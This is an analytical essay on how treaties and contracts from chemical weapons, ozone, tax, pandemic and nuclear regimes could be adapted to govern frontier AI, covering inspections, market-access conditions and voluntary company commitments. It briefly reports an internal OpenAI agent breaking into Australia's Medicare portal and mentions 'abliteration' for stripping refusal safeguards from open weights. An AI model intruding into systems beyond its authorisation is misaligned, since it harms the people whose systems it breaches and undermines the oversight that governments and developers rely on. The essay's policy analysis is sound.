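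Training compute can also understate a model's capability in the short run. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, or make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question. A count of the model's own training compute may miss both methods. A treaty could reduce this problem by copying the convention's treatment of unlisted poisons. It would prohibit the dangerous conduct in general terms and use the compute threshold only to decide who must report and accept inspectors. A developer that built a prohibited model with little compute would still be in breach.

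### Inspecting data centres

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an inspection system for AI based on the OPCW's, with audits of major data centres and challenge inspections at sites suspected of exceeding a compute threshold. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could check the identity of the chips, logs of their activity and records of large training runs.

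The administrative parts of the chemical system would transfer easily to AI. Data-centre owners could declare their chips to a national authority, with a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for inspection. The inspectorate could select sites unpredictably and agree on inspection procedures for each site beforehand.

The inspections would be harder, because running a model leaves fewer physical traces than making a chemical. Samples from a Syrian site revealed signs of nerve agents in November 2025, almost a year after Assad's fall. A finished training run leaves no such trace in the chips. It leaves logs, which the operator can delete or falsify, and model weights, which the operator can move elsewhere. Electricity bills indicate how heavily the chips were used, but not what they computed. Inspectors would therefore need a way to monitor runs in progress, and the treaty would have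 to require operators to keep their logs.

The OPCW's timetable would also be too generous to AI developers. Two visits of 96 hours cover only eight days a year, while a large training run can last for months. With 48 hours' notice, a chemical company would struggle to remove every trace of a banned product from its pipes, but a data-centre operator could stop one job and start another within minutes.

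Inspectors also could not rely on visiting a small random sample of AI sites. Sampling works tolerably for chemical plants because there are thousands of them and few matter much individually. In frontier AI, a handful of data centres matter far more than the rest, and inspectors who missed one could miss the most dangerous training run of the year. They would do better to station staff permanently at the largest sites, as the OPCW did at plants that destroyed chemical weapons, and to spot-check the smaller ones.

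Developers would have more to lose from a leak than chemical companies do, because a thief needs a factory to use a stolen formula but not to use stolen weights. They might accept inspectors who ran tests on the developer's own machines and took away only the results, much as the OPCW's instruments show only matches.

Military secrets would be harder to work around. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, since inspectors might otherwise learn unrelated secrets. Separate buildings wouldn't help if the armed forces used the same models as everyone else. The United States would probably want its president to have the same power to refuse inspections as under its chemical weapons law, and in a frontier AI treaty that power could cover most of the sites worth inspecting.

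## Ozone trade bans and the global minimum tax: enforcement when the home state stays out

American chemical makers supported international inspection partly because they would have lost foreign customers if the United States had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. With frontier AI, the United States seems more likely to stay out of a treaty and protect its companies. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, according to The Irish Times. That month more than 20 other leaders endorsed a call for international controls on frontier models.

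Even if the United States does not join, those leaders can set the terms on which American companies sell, buy and pay tax in their countries. Governments used this power successfully against ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1990s, but when they tried it on low-taxed multinationals in the 2020s, the United States made them retreat.

### Why staying out of the ozone treaty was costly

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and insulation, and to clean electronic circuits. If only some countries had stopped making them, producers could have moved their factories to other countries and exported the chemicals back.

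The treaty dealt with countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. The parties then listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and agreed to stop importing those from non-parties. They promised to consider a third ban, on products made with CFCs but not containing any, which would have covered most electronics.

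A non-party therefore risked losing its supply of CFCs abruptly, while members could reduce their use over several years. If it exported, it also risked losing customers. Each country that joined shrank the market outside the treaty and gave the remaining countries more reason to join.

South Korea had little to fear from the first of these risks. It made 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the third ban could have closed the American and European markets to them. It joined in 1992, partly to avoid that ban. A year later the parties gave up on the ban because nobody could detect whether a factory had cleaned a circuit board with CFCs.

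The parties could exempt a non-party that met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it, so a government that disliked the treaty for political reasons could keep trading with the parties by obeying the rules without signing.

### Payments and substitutes

Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. India and China together had nearly 40% of the world's population, and millions of their households were about to buy a first refrigerator. Neither government wanted to pay to solve a problem that richer countries had caused.

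In London in 1990, the richer parties agreed to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals through a Multilateral Fund. They set aside $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million to cover India and China. Poorer parties also got ten more years than richer ones to meet the limits. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India joined in 1992 because of the promised money and because its potential export market was shrinking.

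The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements. DuPont, the main American producer, said in October 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market within five years, given the right incentives. The United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosols, and its producers expected stricter national rules. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that they preferred a treaty because it would also restrict their foreign competitors and create demand abroad for their new products.

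American support made the trade bans much easier to use. The United States had the largest CFC industry and was enforcing the bans, so other states never had to find out whether they could coerce it.

### How much of the result was due to the trade bans?

The Montreal Protocol meets all three tests of a successful treaty. Every UN member has joined, most have complied, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, American consumption of the main CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) fell from 364,000 tons in 1986 to roughly zero in 1994.

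The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the money. The timing suggests that the bans alone were not enough to bring in poorer countries, since the bans were in the text from 1987 but most of these countries waited until rich ones offered to pay. South Korea's case suggests that the bans did matter, because it joined even though it expected adapting to cost much more than any help it would get from the fund. So the payments probably brought in India and China, and the bans then made it unattractive for almost anyone else to stay out.

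Substitutes were also cheaper than industry had predicted, and many countries might eventually have dropped CFCs without the threat of trade bans. If so, the bans would have mattered most in the first few years, when companies were still choosing between investing in the old chemicals and the new ones. The OECD found very few cases of factories moving to escape the rules.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat of trade restrictions worked because it was credible. Severe punishments often lack credibility because they also hurt the country that imposes them. But a party that banned CFC imports protected its own industry from competitors that did not bear the same costs, so it had good reason to carry out the threat. The import ban applied from January 1990, so Barrett's claim that the parties never had to impose the restrictions is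 not quite right. By 1997, however, only 24 countries, with about 120 million people, remained outside the treaty, so there was little trade left to block.

Negotiators had worried that the bans would conflict with world trade rules, but no government had challenged them by 1997. Smuggling was a bigger problem. Smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year, often disguised as recycled material, which was legal to sell.

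### Collecting the tax that a home state leaves uncollected

Large companies can reduce their taxes by booking profits in countries with very low rates. In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. The Biden administration supported the deal, but Congress never passed the laws needed to implement it.

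The negotiators had planned for that. Three rules apply in turn:

- The country where a company earned the profit may first raise its own tax on it to 15%, through a domestic top-up tax.
- If it does not, the parent company's home state may collect the difference under the income inclusion rule.
- If the home state does not either, other countries where the group operates may collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

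Suppose an American group earns €1 billion in a tax haven that charges 5%, and neither the haven nor the United States collects any more. Leaving aside an allowance for local wages and buildings, the missing tax is:

€1 billion × (15% − 5%) = €100 million

The group also has subsidiaries in Germany and France, which both apply the undertaxed profits rule. They divide the €100 million by a formula that gives equal weight to employees and to tangible assets such as buildings and machines. If Germany has 75% of the group's employees in the two countries and 50% of its assets there, its share is:

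(75% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 62.5%, or €62.5 million

France collects the other €37.5 million. Each country can collect its share by refusing the company's local subsidiary some of the usual tax deductions, so neither needs help from Washington or the tax haven.

The haven and the home state then gain nothing by keeping taxes low, because the group pays 15% anyway and other governments get the money. Like the ozone trade bans, the rule was meant to make staying out costly and to leave little to enforce once every state had joined.

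### How the United States won an exemption

Republicans in Congress objected that foreign governments would be taxing profits that had no connection to their countries. The complaint had some merit, because once a temporary exemption ended, the rule could have reached profits earned in the United States, for example if research credits had reduced a company's American tax rate below 15%. Supporters replied that any country may decide which deductions to allow a subsidiary on its own territory.

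In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill with a retaliatory clause, Section 899. It would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule or taxed digital services. Rates would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to a total increase of 20 points. European and Canadian investors own trillions of dollars of American assets, so their governments took the threat seriously.

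On 28 June 2025 the G7, which includes the United States, announced that American corporate groups would be exempt from the undertaxed profits rule and the income inclusion rule. Congress dropped Section 899 in return. The wider group of governments that had negotiated the minimum tax agreed to the details on 5 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the official justification was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

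That reasoning resembles the ozone treaty's exemption for non-parties that met its limits, but the test for the tax exemption was looser. The United States has its own minimum taxes, but its tax on foreign profits lets a company average its taxes across high-tax and low-tax countries, which the 15% rule was designed to prevent. The group that approved the exemption also decides by consensus, and the United States was a member. As of 5 January, no other country had qualified for the same treatment, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

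The enforcing states can still collect some tax from American groups. The exemption covers only financial years that begin in 2026 or later, and American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes (EY 2026), so Ireland can still raise its tax on an American company's Irish profits to 15%. In the example above, however, Germany and France would get nothing. Only the haven could collect the €100 million, and it would have less reason to do so because no other state would now take the money.

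The United States used similar pressure over shipping. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping body, approved a plan to charge large ships for emissions above set limits. They were due to adopt it in October. The United States threatened governments that supported the plan with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. On 17 October members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. China, which had backed the plan in April, voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained, although the European Union supported the plan.

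### Why one threat worked and the other did not

| | Ozone trade bans | Undertaxed profits rule | Market ban on an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US position | Supported the bans | Opposed the rule | Opposes global controls on AI |
| What a holdout or its companies would lose | CFC supplies and export sales | The benefit of low tax rates | Foreign customers |
| What the enforcing states could use instead | New chemicals, soon cheap | Domestic top-up taxes | Rival models, mostly American or Chinese |
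| Likely retaliation | Little | Higher taxes on foreign investors | Tariffs, or limits on chips and models |
| Unity of the enforcing states | Strong, and growing as more joined | Broke under pressure | Untested |

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but the home state's power to retaliate looks decisive. The states that wanted the minimum tax had a larger combined market than the United States and had already passed the laws they needed. They conceded because retaliation under Section 899 would have hurt each of them, and the small amount of extra tax revenue did not justify the dispute.

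The tax case also suggests that enforcing states can more easily defend powers limited to their own territory. They kept the power to tax profits earned there and gave up the power to tax profits earned elsewhere. But this limit did not always protect a tax. Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 even though it applied only to business done in Canada.

### Making safety a condition of sale

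In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed using the same kind of pressure on AI companies. In a video message to the Barbados summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market, dpa-AFX reports. The Call had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, but the French announcement mentioned no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron's condition would penalize companies that rejected the principles by keeping them out of the market.

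A trade ban on AI would work better if it depended on what each company did, not on whether its home state had joined a treaty. The ozone bans treated all producers in a country alike, so a Korean factory could not escape them by following the treaty's rules on its own. Under a company-based ban, an American developer that passed the required tests could keep selling in Europe even if the United States rejected the treaty.

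Many of the necessary legal powers already exist in the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Countries can get a developer to accept some duties, but not others, by making them a condition of market access. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year worldwide, of which $10 billion comes from those countries. It would spend $200 million on outside tests to keep that business. But if the countries demanded a year's pause in training, and rivals took half its customers as a result, it would lose $25 billion by agreeing and only $10 billion by leaving. So market access alone could probably secure testing and incident reports, but a long pause would require a much larger group of countries, or rivals that paused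 too.

The threat would also have to be credible. A country that banned every American frontier model would hurt its own hospitals, programmers and cyber defenders, so few people would expect the ban to last. A ban on one developer would be much more credible if its competitors complied, because customers could switch to them. Those competitors would gain from the ban, much as DuPont gained from the end of CFCs, and might lobby for it. Some customers might instead switch to Chinese open-weight models, so the condition would also have to apply to new releases of those models.

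American companies could be caught between governments. After Washington's June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models, Macron warned at that month's G7 summit that American AI firms could lose value if access could be switched off, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). That risk gives the companies a reason to resist such orders. But a government willing to withhold a model for its own purposes will not be much deterred by a threat to ban it.

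### Washington's reactions to European rules

The Trump administration has repeatedly threatened to retaliate over foreign rules for American technology companies. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American firms. In August he also threatened to restrict chip exports. That December the US trade representative's office named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including the French AI developer Mistral.

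Most of these threats concerned digital taxes, competition law and social media rules, not the AI Act. They still give the Commission a reason to hesitate before it orders a leading American model off the market. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it applied the same tests to Mistral, but even a fair order would not stop a president from raising tariffs.

Unity may be easier to maintain here than it was over shipping, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models and does not need member states to vote on each decision. A 2023 law also lets the EU answer economic coercion with its own restrictions, including on services, if a large enough majority of members agrees. But a group that included Japan, Britain or Canada would have no such common procedure, and Washington could offer each of them a separate deal.

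### Chips as leverage

A coalition could also withhold the advanced chips needed to make AI, whose production depends on TSMC, ASML and a few mostly South Korean memory makers. If these suppliers refused to serve a developer that broke the rules, it could not replace them soon enough to help. The ozone treaty's ban on exports to non-parties worked on the same principle.

This leverage is much weaker against the United States than it looks. ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in California, and Washington has already used American components to influence where ASML may sell. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support. Europe also needs the finished chips, which American firms mostly design. In December 2026 Macron admitted that it is very hard to make progress without TSMC and Nvidia, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter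 l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026).

Europe is trying to reduce that dependence. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a Paris conference the same week that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that ASML and Mistral promised at the conference to develop European computing capacity together. Such projects take years, so they will not help Europe respond quickly to an American chip embargo.

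Even if chip supplies stopped completely, American developers already have enough chips to train frontier models for some time. Cutting off supplies would therefore be a poor way for the rest of the world to restrain them, though it would give strong leverage to a coalition that included the United States and wanted to restrain someone else.

### Development continues at home

CFC makers produced the chemical to sell it, so they had little reason to keep making it once their markets closed. But a frontier developer can benefit from a model without selling it abroad. It can use the model internally to write software and do research, or offer it only to customers at home, including the armed forces.

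A sales ban therefore protects people in the countries that impose it from a model's ordinary use, but does much less about dangers that cross borders. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal system that no Australian could buy. Thieves could also steal a model that its developer had never released. The AI Act mostly exempts research until a developer puts a model on the market.

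A country also could not easily exclude goods and services made with a banned model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to let in electronics cleaned with CFCs because they could not detect that CFCs had been used. A customs officer has even less chance of telling which model was used in writing a program or designing a drug.

Governments could respond by broadening the condition of sale. A developer that wanted European customers would have to let outside testers examine all its most capable models, including those it used only internally. Developers with many foreign customers might find this worth accepting. But Europe would then be regulating what an American company does in California, and the US government would probably respond as it did to the undertaxed profits rule.

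## Commitments that AI companies sign, and contracts that bind drug makers

If European regulators demanded access to an American developer's internal models, the US government would have less reason to object if the developer had agreed to provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed several promises on AI safety since 2024, including one that the US government did not sign, but none of them is a binding contract. Vaccine makers, however, have signed contracts with the World Health Organization (WHO) that allow it to take disputes to arbitration.

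### Seoul, 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025, explaining at what level it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would keep the risks from its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't do so.

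That last promise was strong, but each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether a model exceeded them. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit, offered nothing specific in return. There was no provision for an inspector or penalties in the commitments.

In March 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks out of the 20 that had promised one, though xAI's was only a draft. The Paris summit was the obvious place to ask the other eight for an explanation, but its programme included no follow-up on the frameworks, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that the time for non-binding commitments had to end.

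The Seoul commitments may still have helped produce binding law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a similar document. Most of the leading developers already had such a document, so they could hardly call the requirement impractical, though lawmakers might have wanted it even without the commitments.

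### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No foreign government signed the accord.

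According to the accord text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor what its models can do and to ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor must each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members receives both sets of reports. The companies commit to this whether or not the law requires it.

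The accord contains no specific promise from the government. The companies may hope for lighter regulation, although the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The value of the outside audit depends on the auditor. The accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can apparently choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants follow common standards and answer to a regulator.

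Trump called the accord "morally binding". By early December his AI task force had added deadlines, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The companies must have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. It is unclear what happens to a company that misses these deadlines.

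Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has brought many cases against firms that broke their own privacy policies. A developer that advertised outside audits but never had any done might face a similar case, or a lawsuit from investors. This risk also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

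### The Paris Call

President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. Governments and companies then signed the same text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Counts of the signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six governments and ten companies on 10 November. The full text published the same day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), lists nine of each. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. By the Barbados summit later that month, the totals had risen to 18 governments and 11 AI leaders.

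OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first to sign. As of 10 November, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, China and the United States had not signed, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Only two of the five American developers with the most compute had signed.

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support testing by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that admits few outside testers today could argue that, given its existing practice, it need not admit more.

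In another, stronger sentence, which is not limited to developers, the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This commitment adds little in a country that has no such standards. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could help governments that can't afford to test models themselves.

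**Shutting models down.** Developers commit to being able to shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. Internal use matters because the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running inside the company. The commitment doesn't cover open weights that others have downloaded. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from such models, for instance by "abliteration", which disables the internal pattern that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

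The Call also doesn't specify when a developer must shut a model down. It contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc notes, so OpenAI could keep running a model that Anthropic would have stopped without either company breaking its promise.

**Incident reporting.** OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion shows why a reporting rule should set a deadline and name someone to contact. The Call does neither, though its signatories commit in general terms to share information and build early warning systems. They only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

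**Whistleblowers.** One of the governments' firmest promises in the Call is to provide secure and confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of losing their jobs or being sued. This would help a developer's employees in London more than those at its San Francisco headquarters, because the British government can change British employment law but not American law. California's frontier AI law already protects some employees who report serious dangers.

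Governments also promise developers some legal certainty about liability for large-scale harm, but not access to their markets. According to Libnanews, the French announcement gave no timetable for carrying out the commitments. The text doesn't provide for a body to check whether signatories keep them, or for a penalty if they don't.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call is too weak. The text supports this criticism, because a company that already publishes safety reports, allows some outside testing and can switch off its own servers could probably sign without changing anything.

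The best argument for such a text is that companies can sign it quickly, even if their home state does not. The UN talks on business and human rights have not produced a treaty in twelve years, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the Call although Washington did not. Such a text also gives governments a list of topics for possible binding rules later, and they could make some of its promises a condition of market access, as Macron has proposed. Governments that want different kinds of oversight can sign it too. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

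Governments may mistake the signatures for an achievement and stop there. After Seoul, most of the companies published frameworks, but the others were not held to account at the next summit. The signatories of the Paris Call could avoid repeating this without a treaty by setting a deadline for each of them to report what it has done, and by publishing the names of those that miss it.

### The Dumfries House Principles

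King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. They came out of confidential discussions that began in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, with help from the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the launch.

Sources disagree on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse calls them signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that they helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but none formally signed. The principles contain no reporting requirement and no means of enforcement. Their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the announcement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

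The principles are bolder than the Paris Call in some respects. Under them, humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, and "technical power confers no right to govern". Developers and the businesses that deploy their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles also call for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems. Companies may have found this language easier to accept because it does not oblige them to do anything specific.

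British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its declarations are not treaties, so a binding agreement would need a separate text.

### How the WHO got vaccine makers to sign contracts

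Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades, a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories collected samples from many countries and passed them to companies. In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu. It objected that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

After four years of talks, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. To get samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, a company must now sign a contract with the WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of these six options:

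| Option | What the company promises | When it must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Donate vaccine | At least 10% of its output | In a pandemic |
| Reserve vaccine for the WHO | At least 10% of its output, at affordable prices | In a pandemic |
| Donate antiviral drugs | An agreed number of treatments | In a pandemic |
| Reserve antiviral drugs for the WHO | An agreed number of treatments, at affordable prices | In a pandemic |
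| License its technology | Fair terms and affordable royalties for makers in developing countries | Possibly earlier |
| License its technology free of charge | No royalties for makers in developing countries, or a licence to the WHO that it can pass on | Possibly earlier |

Suppose a company makes 200 million doses of vaccine during a pandemic and has chosen the first two options at 10% each. It must give the WHO 20 million doses and offer it another 20 million at affordable prices. The WHO can agree on shares between 5% and 20%. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, need to accept only one option from a different list.

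Under the framework, companies that use the network also together pay the WHO about $28 million a year, half the network's estimated cost. By the early 2020s they had paid more than $200 million. Much of the money has gone to laboratories and other preparations in developing countries.

Around 2020 the WHO estimated that the contracts would give it more than 400 million doses of vaccine and 10 million courses of antiviral drugs. The vaccine would be enough to give one dose to about 5% of the world's population, though a new strain of flu might require two doses per person.

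If the WHO and a company can't settle a dispute by negotiation, the contract requires binding arbitration on terms both sides agree to. The WHO therefore doesn't have to wait for the company to sue first, as states usually must under investment treaties. It also doesn't need the company's home state to pass a law.

### Most of the promises are untested

The vaccine and drug deliveries are due only in a flu pandemic, and there has been none since the framework began. The contracts did not cover Covid-19, because it is caused by a coronavirus.

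In a flu pandemic, a company's own government might also want the doses first. During the 2009 pandemic, Australia required the vaccine maker CSL to supply Australians before it filled an American order. A contract between the WHO and a company does not bind the government that controls exports.

The WHO's bargaining power may also weaken as technology improves. In 2013 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of a new bird flu, H7N9. Researchers working with Novartis used the sequence to build a virus for a vaccine within days, before physical samples had reached the United States. A company that needs only a virus's genetic sequence has less reason to sign a contract for samples.

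The WHO's members tried to deal with these problems in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. It provides for a system that covers sequence data as well as samples from any pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Companies that joined would sign contracts with the WHO and aim to make 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to it in a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

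The details depend on an annex, which negotiators were due to present to the World Health Assembly in May 2026. States can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it enters into force. The difficult issues include how far to standardise the contracts and whether people who use the sequence data must identify themselves. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, but an American company could still sign a contract with the organisation.

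### What could an international body offer AI developers?

Vaccine makers signed the contracts because they needed a new sample whenever the virus changed and had few other sources. An international AI body would need to offer developers something similarly useful, and it is not obvious what that would be.

| Offer | Why a developer might want it | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| One safety test that all members accept | It avoids a separate test in each country | The certificate is worth little unless large markets accept it |
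| Secret information about weapons and hacking | It helps the developer block dangerous requests | Its own government may provide it already |
| Health or language data from many countries | It could improve models where public data are scarce | The developer can manage without it |
| Joint purchasing by governments | It brings in a large, steady customer | The richest governments are already customers |

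Secret information seems the closest equivalent to a virus sample. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to build a filter that detects dangerous questions about them, which it could not easily have done alone. But nuclear-armed states would not give such secrets to an international body, and an American developer can get help from the US government.

Reports of new attacks would be easier to share. Hackers keep changing their methods, and a developer will miss some of these if it sees only its own users. However, several of the largest developers already exchange such reports through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

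The common test is the most promising offer. A developer would submit each new frontier model, including those it used only internally, and pay a fee. The body would have to finish its tests by a fixed deadline. If a model passed, the member states would allow it onto their markets without testing it again. Medicine regulators already do something similar. The United States and the European Union, for example, rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories. The member states would first have to agree to accept the results, since the body could not promise this on its own.

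Such a contract should also give the developer regular duties, to avoid the main weakness of the flu contracts. If the developer's main duty were to shut down a model in an emergency, nobody would know until then whether it could or would do so. The body could require practice shutdowns, tests of each new model, and incident reports within days.

Arbitration would make such a contract easier to enforce. The United States and China both belong to the New York Convention, so an AI body that won an award against an American developer could ask an American court to collect the money, even if the United States had joined no AI treaty. Money awards are easier to enforce than orders to shut down a model, so the contract could set in advance the sum due for each type of breach. Some courts might refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the harm.

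Companies that refused to sign would not have these duties. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta did not sign even the voluntary Paris Call at its launch, so they would probably accept a binding contract only if they expected to lose customers without it. A developer that signed could also decline to renew the contract, as a vaccine maker might if it no longer needed the samples.

A company's home state could still prevent it from honoring a contract. If Anthropic had signed a contract giving foreign testers access to its newest models, it would have had to break either that contract or the US government's order of June 2026. The contract might excuse Anthropic for obeying its government, but the testers would still not have access.

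## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the AI proposals modelled on it

A treaty can oblige a developer's home state to let foreign testers in, which a contract with the developer can't do. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons admits international inspectors to its nuclear plants, including private ones. In return, these countries may buy nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Several proposals for an AI treaty borrow from this exchange.

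### What each side promised

The NPT has about 190 parties in two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and the treaty sets no date by which they must disarm. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Article | What it provides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states must not hand over nuclear weapons or help non-nuclear states make them | No one |
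| II | Non-nuclear states must not make or acquire them | The IAEA, under Article III |
| III | Non-nuclear states must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and nobody may export such material to them without safeguards | The IAEA |
| IV | All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can must help others use it | No one |
| VI | All parties must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament | No one |

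The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian plants it may inspect.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear bombs, asked the International Court of Justice to enforce the promise of disarmament. The court had advised in 1996 that states must hold disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion. But in 2016 it dismissed the case against Britain, by its president's casting vote, because it found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began.

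Companies have no rights of their own under the NPT, so a reactor builder can't use Article IV to challenge a refused export licence. Their duties come from national law, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A Japanese power company, for example, keeps records of its nuclear material and admits inspectors because Japanese law requires it to.

Some companies escaped these national controls. From the 1980s a network around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium-enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had some of the parts made at a private factory in Malaysia. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state, including those outside the NPT, to pass laws against such trade. The Council could in principle impose a similar duty for AI without waiting for states to ratify a treaty, but the United States and China could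 each veto it.

### From a missing kilogram to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors work much like accountants. Each plant records the nuclear material it receives, ships and holds, and the government passes the figures to the agency. The inspectors compare them with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and has 309 kg at the end:

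300 + 50 − 40 − 309 = 1 kg unaccounted for

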